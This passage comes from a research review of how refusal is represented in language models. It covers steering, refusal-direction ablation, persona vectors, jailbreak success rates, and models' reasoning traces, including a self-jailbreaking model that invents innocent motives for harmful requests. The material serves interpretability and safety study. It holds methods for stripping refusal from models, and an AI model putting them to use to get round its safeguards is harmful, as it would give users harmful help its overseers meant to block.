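Khindkar and Povarova also added a harm direction to the questions about instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its use of words associated with harm and formal refusal rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of equal size, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.2. Their word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals. Even so, the result supports Joad and colleagues' finding that a direction can change the form of a refusal separately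 from the decision to refuse.

### Many directions and one outcome

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make the geometric case against a single direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from random vectors, rather than subtracting averages, and used gradient descent to optimise each vector for three properties: adding it should induce refusal, ablating it should remove refusal, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged.

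They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. A cone of n dimensions contains every vector

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose vectors affected refusal, though some vectors in the larger cones had only weak effects. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions.

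Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent in a network with many layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined.

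Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this criterion and controlled refusal better than random vectors did, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. Ablating more of them together in Gemma 2 2B removed more refusals. They conclude that refusal depends on several independent mechanisms.

But several independent directions could contribute to a single refusal mechanism, so their independence doesn't show that there is more than one. Suppose that three signals each have a strength of 3, and that the model refuses when their sum exceeds 7. The sum is 9, so the model refuses. Removing any one signal reduces the sum to 6, and the model answers. Each signal has its own direction, removing one doesn't change the others, and removing two lowers the sum further, but the model still makes only one decision, based on the total.

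This reply is more plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated by adding or ablating an ordinary difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may limit the method's ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that refusal vectors with low cosine similarity acted through largely the same parts of the network also supports the reply.

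It is also unclear whether these directions correspond to different categories of harm. Wollschläger and colleagues used mixed harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a broad safety benchmark, and did not compute a direction for each category. In Gemma 2 2B, choosing the most effective of a few directions for each prompt worked better than ablating one direction and sampling several responses. This suggests that different prompts depend on somewhat different directions, but the comparison did not separate the prompts by category of harm.

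### Does refusal depend on harm or on broader moral content?

Reblitz-Richardson compared two possible bases for refusal in four models, a general signal of harm and a wider range of moral information. A direction derived from prompts about hacking and fraud should also work on hate speech if refusal depends on the general signal and both kinds of prompt produce it. If refusal depends on the wider range of information, a narrow set of prompts could miss part of it.

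The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests on which Ai2's open model OLMo-3-7B made opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the two requests in each pair and measured how much the model's internal refusal and judgement signals changed. Some swaps covered only a harm direction, while others covered up to 16 directions from a broader moral subspace built from stories, fables and ethical scenarios. The table gives each effect as a fraction of the full swap's effect, and also includes smaller experiments of the same kind in Llama and Qwen.

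| Model | Refusal, harm direction only | Refusal, moral subspace | Moral judgement, moral subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

In OLMo, swapping more than three moral directions increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm and not on broader moral content. In Llama, the moral subspace had about the same effect on refusal as on judgement, and a larger effect than the harm direction alone. The Qwen result was inconclusive, with only 19 pairs.

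Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B also seems to depend on harm, but the evidence is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm.

The contrast between OLMo and Llama is only suggestive. In OLMo, the 95% interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal is −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe harmful requests in one test, which leaves little refusal behaviour to explain. Evidence that Llama uses the harm direction is also weak, because Reblitz-Richardson's steering result for that model failed its random-direction control.

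If Llama's refusals depend on broader moral content, a direction from one set of harmful prompts should cover other harms less fully in Llama than in the other models. Joad and colleagues' curated direction removed fewer safety refusals in Llama (65%) than in Qwen (92%) or Gemma (96%). But they used an earlier version of Llama, and a poorer estimate of the direction in Llama would produce the same difference.

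### Holding out whole categories

None of these studies reports separate results for privacy, copyright or political censorship. Joad and colleagues' curated direction shows how a test might work, because its extraction set contained no prompts from the four categories unrelated to harm. A fuller test would leave out one category at a time, compute a direction from the others, and compare it with the held-out category's own direction:

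transfer ratio = refusals removed by the direction from other categories / refusals removed by the category's own direction

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 privacy requests. If ablating the privacy direction leaves 10 refusals and ablating the direction from other categories leaves 30, the reductions are 80 and 60, so the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. If the privacy direction also fails to reduce refusal, as several of Joad and colleagues' directions did in Gemma, the ratio isn't informative.

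Each category would need harmless prompts on the same subject and from the same source as its harmful prompts. For privacy, researchers could pair requests for a private person's address with requests for a public office's address. For copyright, they could pair requests for the full text of a recent song with requests for an out-of-copyright poem. Several independent samples per category would show how much the ratio depends on the choice of prompts. Every direction should be computed from the same number of prompts.

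For some of these categories, researchers would need to check whether the response provides what the user asked for, as well as measure refusal rates. A model that stops refusing a copyright request may invent the text if it hasn't memorized it. A model that stops refusing a political question may give an evasive answer, as Gemma often did when asked about its instructions.

Researchers could test whether a harm category has its own component by ablating only the part of its direction that is perpendicular to the direction from the other categories. If refusal falls in that category but not in the others, refusal there depends partly on something specific to the category. Adding the same part to harmless prompts would show whether it can trigger refusal or only changes the reason the model gives for refusing.

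## What happens when the chat template or prompt format changes?

The available tests suggest that refusal directions often survive a change in prompt format, but most of these tests also change something else, such as the model's weights. A new format could weaken a direction because of where the direction comes from. Researchers extract most refusal directions from prompts written as a single user message in the model's own chat template, usually at one of the closing tokens, and chat models rely heavily on those tokens when they begin a refusal.

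### Which tokens the direction comes from

In Llama-3's template, five tokens follow the user's request.

| Position from the end | Token |
|---|---|
| 5 | marker that ends the user's turn |
| 4 | marker that opens a header |
| 3 | the word "assistant" |
| 2 | marker that closes the header |
| 1 | blank line |

The model predicts the first token of its answer from the activation at the blank line. Template tokens that come before the user's request can't attend to it, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks.

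The best token position for extracting a refusal direction varies between models. Arditi and colleagues' search selected the last closing token in the Qwen and Llama-2 models, but the marker that ends the user's turn in both Llama-3 models. That marker comes right after the token where Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness, and before the word "assistant". So two vectors both called a "refusal direction" may come from different stages of processing between reading a request and answering it.

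A missing template token doesn't prevent an intervention, because researchers usually add or ablate the vector at every token. The activations that the vector acts on may change, though. Suppose that a format shifts every activation at the extraction point by the same vector b. The difference in means is then

(μ + b) − (ν + b) = μ − ν = r

Two formats can therefore give exactly the same direction but different refusal rates, because b can move harmful prompts above or below the refusal threshold.

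### Do models decide at the closing tokens?

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) tested how much chat models rely on the chat template's closing tokens. It used six models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and paired harmful prompts from JailbreakBench with Alpaca instructions of the same token length.

They first measured how each attention head, at the last closing token, divides its attention among all the tokens so far. When the prompt was harmful, some heads in every model shifted their attention strongly from the request to the closing tokens. In one Llama-3-8B head, attention moved from a noun in the request to the word "assistant". This is only suggestive, since attention to a token doesn't show that the model uses the information there.

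A second experiment tested whether it does:

1. Run a harmful prompt and its harmless partner, and store the values that each attention head can read from earlier tokens.
2. Return to the last closing token of the harmful prompt, and replace the values it reads with those from the harmless prompt. Do this either for the request's tokens or for the other closing tokens.
3. Begin with the most influential heads and add the others one by one.
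4. Measure how far the final activation moves towards the harmless one along a difference-in-means direction.

The result is a fraction,

effect = (score after replacement − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

where 0 means no change and 1 means that the activation scores as if the prompt had been harmless. Replacing the values at the closing tokens had a large effect after only a few heads. Replacing them at the request's tokens had little effect, and in most models a wide gap remained as the number of heads grew.

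The model may still recognise harm earlier, at the end of the request, and pass that information to the closing tokens. When Leong and colleagues replaced the values at the request's tokens, the closing tokens kept the information they had already taken from the harmful request. The experiment therefore shows that the last token gets its information about harm mainly through the other closing tokens, not directly from the request, which is compatible with earlier recognition.

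The score is also ambiguous. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy, but it would do so whether it tracked the model's decision or only the subject of the prompt. Leong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing behaviour. They replaced the values at the closing tokens in a proportion of the attention heads while the models responded to harmful prompts from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. Although the requests stayed the same, compliance rose about as much as, or more than, it did under three established jailbreaks. The difference between the intervention and the jailbreaks was clearest in the two Llama-3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks better than the other models did.

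Jailbreaks seem to interfere with the same tokens. In Llama-3-8B, successful jailbreaks reduced the harm signal at all five closing tokens. When a jailbreak failed, the signal began low but rose sharply in the middle layers at the tokens from "assistant" onwards.

Leong and colleagues regard this reliance on the template as a shortcut that makes safety training fragile, though they caution that some models may not have it. The reliance may also have little to do with safety. A transformer has to gather the information it needs for its answer by the last closing token, so other early decisions, such as which language to answer in, might depend on the same tokens. Repeating the replacement experiment on such a decision would show whether refusal is unusual in relying on them.

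### Template directions inside the response

The tokens a model generates come after the template tokens and are ordinary text. Leong and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B's directions from the template's closing tokens still separate harmful from harmless text in the first 50 tokens of responses. The harmful responses came from successful jailbreaks. Directions from the middle layers, such as layer 14, remained fairly accurate across all 50 tokens.

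They then added such a direction to any response token whose projection exceeded a threshold. The table gives the success rates of the three jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreak | Without the direction | With the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
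| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

So a direction computed before the response begins can stop a harmful answer partway through. These rates cover only attacks, so they don't measure how often the method would interrupt a harmless answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserted the template's assistant header into unfinished responses. Activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation became clearer as the response got longer. This held for models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. The header tokens seem to carry information about the preceding text, even in places where the template would never put them. These results show that harmful and harmless content can be told apart at the inserted position, but they leave open whether the direction from the usual position would also control refusal there.

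### From chat models to base models

Base models are a harder test because they have not been trained on a chat template. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared three base models with their chat versions on JailbreakBench. The base models refused 48% of the harmful prompts on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Some refusal therefore exists before the fine-tuning to which Arditi and colleagues had attributed it.

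Kissane and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 pairs of prompts in each model, then applied both the base and the chat direction to the base model. They had to adapt the prompt format to each model.

| Base model | Prompt format | Adding the chat direction | Ablating the chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | the chat model's template | more refusals | almost no refusals left |
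| Gemma 2 9B | altered version of the template | more refusals | almost no refusals left |
| LLaMA 1 7B | plain labels for user and assistant | more refusals | little change |

In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction made the base model refuse over 88% of harmful prompts. Gemma's base model had mostly repeated the instruction or written nonsense under the original template, so the researchers changed the label for the model's turn to "assistant" and added colons. The chat direction presumably came from the original template, in which case it still worked after both the template and the weights changed.

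LLaMA 1 is harder to explain. Removing the base model's vector also left refusals in its chat version, Vicuna, largely intact, while removing Vicuna's own vector worked. LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three whose training data predates ChatGPT, so chat training may have changed its refusal mechanism more. But the prompt formats also differed, because Kissane and colleagues left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's first message, when they tested the base model. The kind of refusal may also have mattered. With its own direction added, LLaMA 1 often said it didn't understand or couldn't help, and Joad and colleagues' results suggest that a direction derived from harmful prompts is less reliable for removing such refusals.

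Readers of the post questioned whether Qwen and Gemma are strictly base models. The pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen 1.5 model tested, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. If Qwen 1.5's data resembled Qwen2's, its base model had already been trained on dialogues, which would explain why it handles the chat template well. The successful transfer in Qwen would then be less surprising, because both models would have had some chat training.

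A comment under the post reports the clearest effect of changing only the format. Pythia 12B, a base model, refused 13% of harmful prompts when plain "User" and "Assistant" labels surrounded the request. With the same weights and Vicuna's system prompt, which introduces a helpful and polite assistant, it refused 100%. Many of those refusals were again claims of incompetence, and without figures for harmless prompts we can't tell whether the model refused everything. Another commenter suggested that a base model would predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

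### When a system prompt sets a character

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* examined how a persona affects refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Zhong and Li computed two directions at the last closing token. The refusal direction came from the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, under a system prompt for a helpful assistant. For the persona direction, they wrote eight system prompts that ask for full and direct answers and eight that ask for evasion and refusal, and combined each with 15 questions. They kept about 200 coherent responses of each kind that followed the instructions, then subtracted the average activation for the evasive responses from the average for the direct ones.

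The persona direction is therefore built to contrast compliance with refusal, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction at layer 20 was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li added the persona direction at that layer while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts, then tried several ways to restore refusal. The table gives the refusal rates.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
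|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| … and refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| … and refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| … and refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
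| … and persona ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| … and a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

In Llama, 42% of the responses under the persona vector were harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic, so the drop in refusals was only partly due to compliance.

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal in its earlier layers and the persona then blocks its expression in the late ones. Some rows are weaker evidence for this than they look. Ablating the persona at layer 20 only undoes the addition made at that layer, and ablating it at layer 18 can't help because the vector hasn't been added yet. The layer 22 result is more informative, especially compared with the random control, and suggests that the vector suppresses refusal mainly through layers after 22. But the researchers never added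 the persona before layer 20, so its effect could only appear late.

Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 also gave ambiguous results. In Llama, one safety classifier labelled 98% of the resulting responses unsafe, while a judge that scored harmful detail from 0 to 3 gave them an average of 0.01. The combination of vectors may have damaged the text, in which case this result is weak evidence about where refusal forms.

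Zhong and Li also argue that the low cosines rule out direct cancellation, in which the persona vector subtracts the refusal component. But they added the vector at three times a reference length, so with a cosine of −0.18 it still subtracts 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length along the refusal direction. In Qwen, it subtracts 0.84 of that length. Whether this is enough to stop a refusal depends on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie at layer 20, but cancellation would also explain why adding the refusal direction back at layer 22 helps.

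A real system prompt affects the model from the first layer, so it could weaken refusal at an earlier stage than the added vector can. Chua and colleagues' result for jailbreaks that assign a persona suggests this, since the refusal reading itself fell. The two possibilities have different consequences for a direction. As a made-up example, suppose a harmful prompt projects to 7, a harmless one projects to 2, and the model refuses above 5.

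| Effect of the character | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Refusal threshold | Response to the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 5 | refuses |
| Lowers every projection by 3 | 4 | −1 | 5 | answers |
| Raises the threshold by 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | answers |

In both cases, adding 2 to every projection makes the model refuse the harmful prompt again and still answer the harmless one. A monitor that flags projections above 5 would catch the harmful prompt only in the last case. Measuring projections under actual character prompts would therefore help distinguish the two cases and show whether a threshold set under the default system prompt still works.

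### Formats these studies leave open

None of these studies takes a direction from one format and applies it under another while keeping the model and requests the same. The results below come closest.

| Change of format | What the studies measured | Same direction applied across the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing tokens to response tokens | sorting and addition (Leong and colleagues) | yes |
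| Assistant header inside a response | sorting (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | not established |
| Chat model to base model | addition and ablation (Kissane and colleagues) | yes, but the weights changed too |
| Different system prompt | refusal rates in Pythia; effect of a persona vector (Zhong and Li) | no |
| No closing tokens | refusal rates (Zhao and colleagues) | no |
| Another model's template | – | no |
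| Several turns | – | no |
| Tool calls | – | no |

Conversations with several turns or tool calls are harder to handle than single messages because the harmful content may be in an earlier turn, or in a document that a tool returned, with other template markers between it and the answer. A direction might still classify these conversations correctly, because header tokens collect information from a long stretch of preceding text. Steering is less certain to work, because adding a vector at every token would also change the activations on earlier answers and tool output.

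Small formatting details can matter too. Zhong and Li found that steered models gave systematically different results when they padded shorter prompts at the start to process several at once, probably because the intervention also affected the padding. Researchers comparing formats should therefore process the prompts in the same way for each format.

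## Does a direction control refusal in models that reason before answering?

Refusal directions also work in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but the effect depends heavily on the content of that reasoning. In one small model, steering against refusal succeeded on 39% of harmful prompts when the model had to keep its original reasoning, and on 94% when it could write new reasoning while being steered.

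### What a reasoning trace adds

An ordinary chat model begins its refusal or answer straight after the template's closing tokens. A reasoning model first writes a trace, often several paragraphs long, between two special markers. The decision to refuse can form before the trace, at any sentence within it, or at the closing marker.

An intervention can also act through the reasoning trace, because every token the model writes becomes input for later tokens. If steering changes an early sentence, that sentence stays in the context and can influence the answer even after the steering stops. But a sentence such as "I should decline this" can also bring back a refusal signal that an intervention has just removed.

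The same prompt can also lead to different reasoning traces, because models usually sample each token at random from the likely ones. Some models skip the trace on certain subjects, and *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found a direction that controls whether the trace is skipped in a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Steering with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

*Beyond a Single Direction* separates these influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. The researchers computed one difference in means at the last token before the reasoning trace and another at the end of the trace. They subtracted a multiple of one of these vectors from the activations at a single layer, at every token, while the model responded to 100 JailbreakBench prompts that it normally refuses.

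| Direction subtracted | Trace | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0% |
| End of prompt | original, held fixed | 39% |
| End of trace | original, held fixed | 43% |
| End of prompt | removed | 70% |
| End of prompt | rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | the rewritten trace, held fixed | 48% |

When the original trace is held fixed, steering changes the activations but not the text the model continues from, and compliance is 39%. Removing the trace raises compliance to 70%, which suggests that the original reasoning supports refusal. Letting the model write a new trace under steering raises it to 94%. In the last row, the new trace is kept but steering is switched off, and compliance is 48%, about half the full effect.

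The study doesn't report a baseline for the 70% figure, which would be the unsteered model's result without a trace. The researchers chose the test prompts because the model refuses them with its usual trace, so changing the trace can only raise compliance. Some of the 70% may therefore come from removing the trace rather than from steering.

Four of the rows form a two-by-two comparison.

| | No steering | Steering |
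|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0% | 39% |
| Trace written under steering | 48% | 94% |

*Beyond a Single Direction* describes this as a "dual-signal mechanism", in which activations and trace jointly encode refusal. The numbers are also compatible with a single decision that both influence. Suppose the model refuses when one total exceeds a threshold, that this total is normally distributed across prompts, and that steering and the new trace each lower it by a fixed amount. Steering would have to lower the total by 1.6 standard deviations to raise compliance from 48% to 94%, and the new trace would have to lower it by 1.8 to raise compliance from 39% to 94%. With neither change, the predicted compliance rate is 3%, close to the observed 0%, although the choice of prompts guaranteed that 0%.

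A random direction would have been a useful control, especially for the rewritten trace. The model always generated the most likely token, so even a small disturbance could have changed one word and then the rest of the trace. Some of the new traces might have led to compliance for that reason alone.

The labels are also imprecise. On 50 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, their safety classifier correctly identified 84% of refusals and 88% of the other responses. A search for stock phrases found only 36% of refusals, which suggests that reasoning models often refuse without using those phrases. One response printed as an example of "compliance" lists possible methods in general terms and then recommends studying defence instead. The difference between 39% and 43% could therefore be due to labelling errors, but the larger gaps are unlikely to be.

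### Where in the trace the outcome is settled

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) located the decision to refuse by sampling instead of steering. They studied the same Llama model, a Qwen model also distilled from R1, Qwen3-8B (distilled from a larger Qwen model) and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to apply written safety policies in its reasoning trace.

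They first measured how much the reasoning trace affects the answer. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five traces, then five answers from each trace. A judge model scored every answer with the StrongREJECT rubric, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. If the trace determines how harmful the answer is, answers that follow the same trace should have similar scores.

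| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this reduction occurs because a standard deviation computed from 5 answers is smaller on average than one computed from 25. If a model complied at random one time in ten, regardless of its reasoning trace, the figure would still fall by about a third. Qwen3-8B's fall of 38% is therefore weak evidence, but GPT-OSS-20B's fall of over 90% is far too large to explain this way.

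To find the point at which the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues used the following procedure on the R1-distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B:

1. Select prompts whose scores vary widely between traces (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all within a trace (at most 0.03 on average). Draw 32 of these at random for each model.
2. Split a trace into sentences and keep only the first few.
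3. Let the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times, and score the answers.
4. Repeat with one more sentence each time. The outcome is settled once the ten answers agree.

In the distilled Llama model, the answers began to agree very early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement increased gradually over the trace. Both findings apply only to prompts where whether the model refuses depends on the trace, since the selection excludes prompts that a model always refuses.

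The wording of the first sentence mattered a great deal. Yamaguchi and colleagues forced the distilled Llama model to begin with a given sentence and sampled 15 continuations. Among the openings they print for six prompts, all nine that describe someone else asking for help led to average scores of 0.07 or lower. Openings that take up the task in the first person ("I'm trying to figure out how to...") led to scores between 0.18 and 0.99. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models learned from R1's traces, though nobody has tested that explanation.

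When a model refuses a prompt in two runs and answers it in three, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same in all five. A direction computed from those activations may therefore show how likely a refusal is, but not which runs will end in one.

### Directions from the prompt and from inside the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two directions for each model. The first is the difference in means between prompts the model consistently refused and those it consistently answered, averaged over the template tokens between the request and the trace. The second compares traces that always led to refusal with traces that always led to compliance, averaged over all tokens of the trace. The best layers for the trace direction were later in the network (19 to 23) than those for the first direction (15 to 17).

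They ablated each direction at every layer and token. The table shows the share of 487 held-out prompts that counted as refused, and the average score on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. "Prompt" and "trace" indicate the source of each direction.

| Model | Refused, no ablation | Refused, prompt | Refused, trace | Score on 24 prompts, prompt | Score on 24 prompts, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
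| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, yet both lowered refusal in every model. Low similarity is expected when the directions come from different tokens and different contrasts, as Llorente-Saguer's results for harm directions showed. The direction from the contrast within the trace may also partly track the subject of the text rather than a decision to refuse, because traces that lead to refusal discuss ethics and policy, while traces that lead to compliance contain steps and plans.

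The clearest difference between the two is in the distilled Llama model, where the trace direction worked much better. That seems to conflict with *Beyond a Single Direction*, which reached 94% compliance in the same model with a direction from the end of the prompt. The methods differ in several ways:

- *Beyond a Single Direction* subtracted a multiple of the direction, which can push an activation well past zero, while ablation stops at zero.
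- It contrasted refused harmful prompts with everyday Alpaca instructions, while Yamaguchi and colleagues drew both groups from harmful and borderline prompts.
- It tested prompts that this one model refuses, while the 24 prompts are ones that all four models refuse, and so are probably harder.
- It counted any answer labelled as compliance, while StrongREJECT gives vague answers a low score.

Applying both interventions to the same prompts would show which difference matters. Until then, the weak ablation result is not good evidence that the end of the prompt is the wrong place to compute a direction.

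Ablation also did more damage to these reasoning models than Arditi and colleagues had reported for ordinary chat models. With the trace direction removed, scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the prompt direction left 40% of responses to the 24 prompts unfinished, some of them stuck in loops or unreadable. Unfinished responses counted as zero, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94. The model's low score therefore comes more from broken text than from surviving refusals.

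Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. Alternatively, a long reasoning trace may give a small disturbance more chances to cause an error. Ablating a random direction on the same tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

### How the signal changes along the trace

Averaging over the whole trace hides any change within it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) instead tracked refusal token by token. They trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations to distinguish refusals of AdvBench prompts from responses to ordinary chat, then applied it at each token of the traces that reasoning models wrote for harmful prompts.

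In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, around the marker that closes the reasoning trace. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models. Two safer models, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues conclude that an intention to refuse is present throughout the unsafe models' traces and that something suppresses it at the end.

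The classifier can't fully support that reading, because its two training groups differ in harm as well as in response. A high score in the middle of the trace may only mean that the text concerns something harmful. In that case, the drop may mark the point where the activations begin to reflect the coming answer, rather than the loss of an earlier intention to refuse. In Zhao and colleagues' chat models, the activations began to reflect the coming answer at the last closing token.

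Yin and colleagues also intervened on attention heads whose output lowers the refusal score at the end of the trace. Silencing about 3% of heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. On JailbreakBench, the two distilled models they report in detail started at 31% and 32%. This shows that the heads contribute to harmful answers, but not that they specifically suppress refusal, because the study has no comparison with random heads and no refusal rate for harmless prompts.

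Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found changes earlier in the trace of s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning. The examples contained no harmful material, yet the fine-tuned model answered many harmful prompts that the original model had refused. In its traces, it often supplied an innocent explanation that the user had not given, such as that the user might be a researcher.

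They computed a compliance direction and a harmfulness direction in the parent model, using system prompts that asked for opposite behaviour, and applied both to s1.1-7B. In 102 hand-checked examples, a sentence with an innocent explanation raised the projection onto the compliance direction by 3.1 on average and lowered the projection onto the harmfulness direction by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained such an explanation, the changes shrank to −0.2 and 0.1, which indicates that the effect depends on the sentence's content rather than its position in the trace.

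Adding the harmfulness direction just after such a sentence restored refusals, and adding larger amounts restored more. So a direction from a model that doesn't reason can still work inside the reasoning trace of one that does, at least when the reasoning model is a fine-tuned version of the other. However, Yong and Bach report this result only for harmful prompts and without a random direction for comparison, so they don't show that the effect is selective.

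Their harmfulness reading drops midway through the trace, whereas Yin and colleagues' refusal score stays high until the end. The two studies used different models and measures. Yin and colleagues also rescaled every trace to the same length before plotting, which could blur a drop that occurs at a different sentence in each trace.

When Yin and colleagues cut traces short, refusals became more frequent, but in *Beyond a Single Direction*, compliance was higher when the trace was removed. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference. *Beyond a Single Direction* used only prompts whose traces end in refusal, so removing the trace removed support for refusing. Across harmful prompts in general, many traces in these models lead towards an answer, and cutting them short removes that influence.

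### How much depends on small distilled models

The most detailed results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that learned to reason by imitating another model's reasoning traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for its distilled models. A distilled model may have learned which openings precede refusals in R1's traces without learning to weigh a request over several sentences. That would explain why the first sentence of its reasoning has such a strong effect on whether it refuses.

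GPT-OSS-20B, the main point of comparison, behaves differently from the distilled models. Its outcomes form more gradually and hardly vary once the reasoning trace is fixed. But it is also larger and had explicit safety training as well as reinforcement learning, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Ablating the direction lowered refusal in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, so this broad result depends least on the type of model.

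There is more evidence about larger models' behaviour than about their directions. Yong and Bach found innocent explanations in the reasoning traces of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but they steered only the 7-billion-parameter one. When asked directly, the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful prompts as unsafe, but the test contained no harmless prompts, which weakens this as evidence that the models recognise harm. Kompella and Mahajan steered a larger reasoning model, Sarvam-30B, and found that adding a harm direction had a lasting effect only when they added it at every generation step.

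Sarvam-30B is also the only one of these models that researchers steered on non-English prompts. A reasoning model given a Yoruba prompt might write its trace in Yoruba or English. If it writes in English, an English direction might work on the trace even if it works poorly on the prompt. Researchers could test this by steering the model on the same Yoruba prompts, first with a fixed trace in each language and then letting the model rewrite the trace.

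## How does refusal learned by preference tuning carry over to the same conditions?

Researchers who add or ablate a direction are changing a model already trained to refuse. That training can carry over to other languages, harms, formats and reasoning traces to a different extent than the direction does. Gemma 2 9B answers more than half of the harmful Yoruba prompts in PolyRefuse, so its safety training carried over poorly to Yoruba. Adding an English direction still makes it refuse about half of the prompts it used to answer.

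The training objective doesn't settle the question. Suppose that annotators prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for a prompt x. DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π gives the probabilities of the model in training, π₀ gives those of a frozen copy from before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the copy does. If every pair is in English, the formula contains nothing about Thai prompts, and refusal in Thai changes only because the two languages share parameters.

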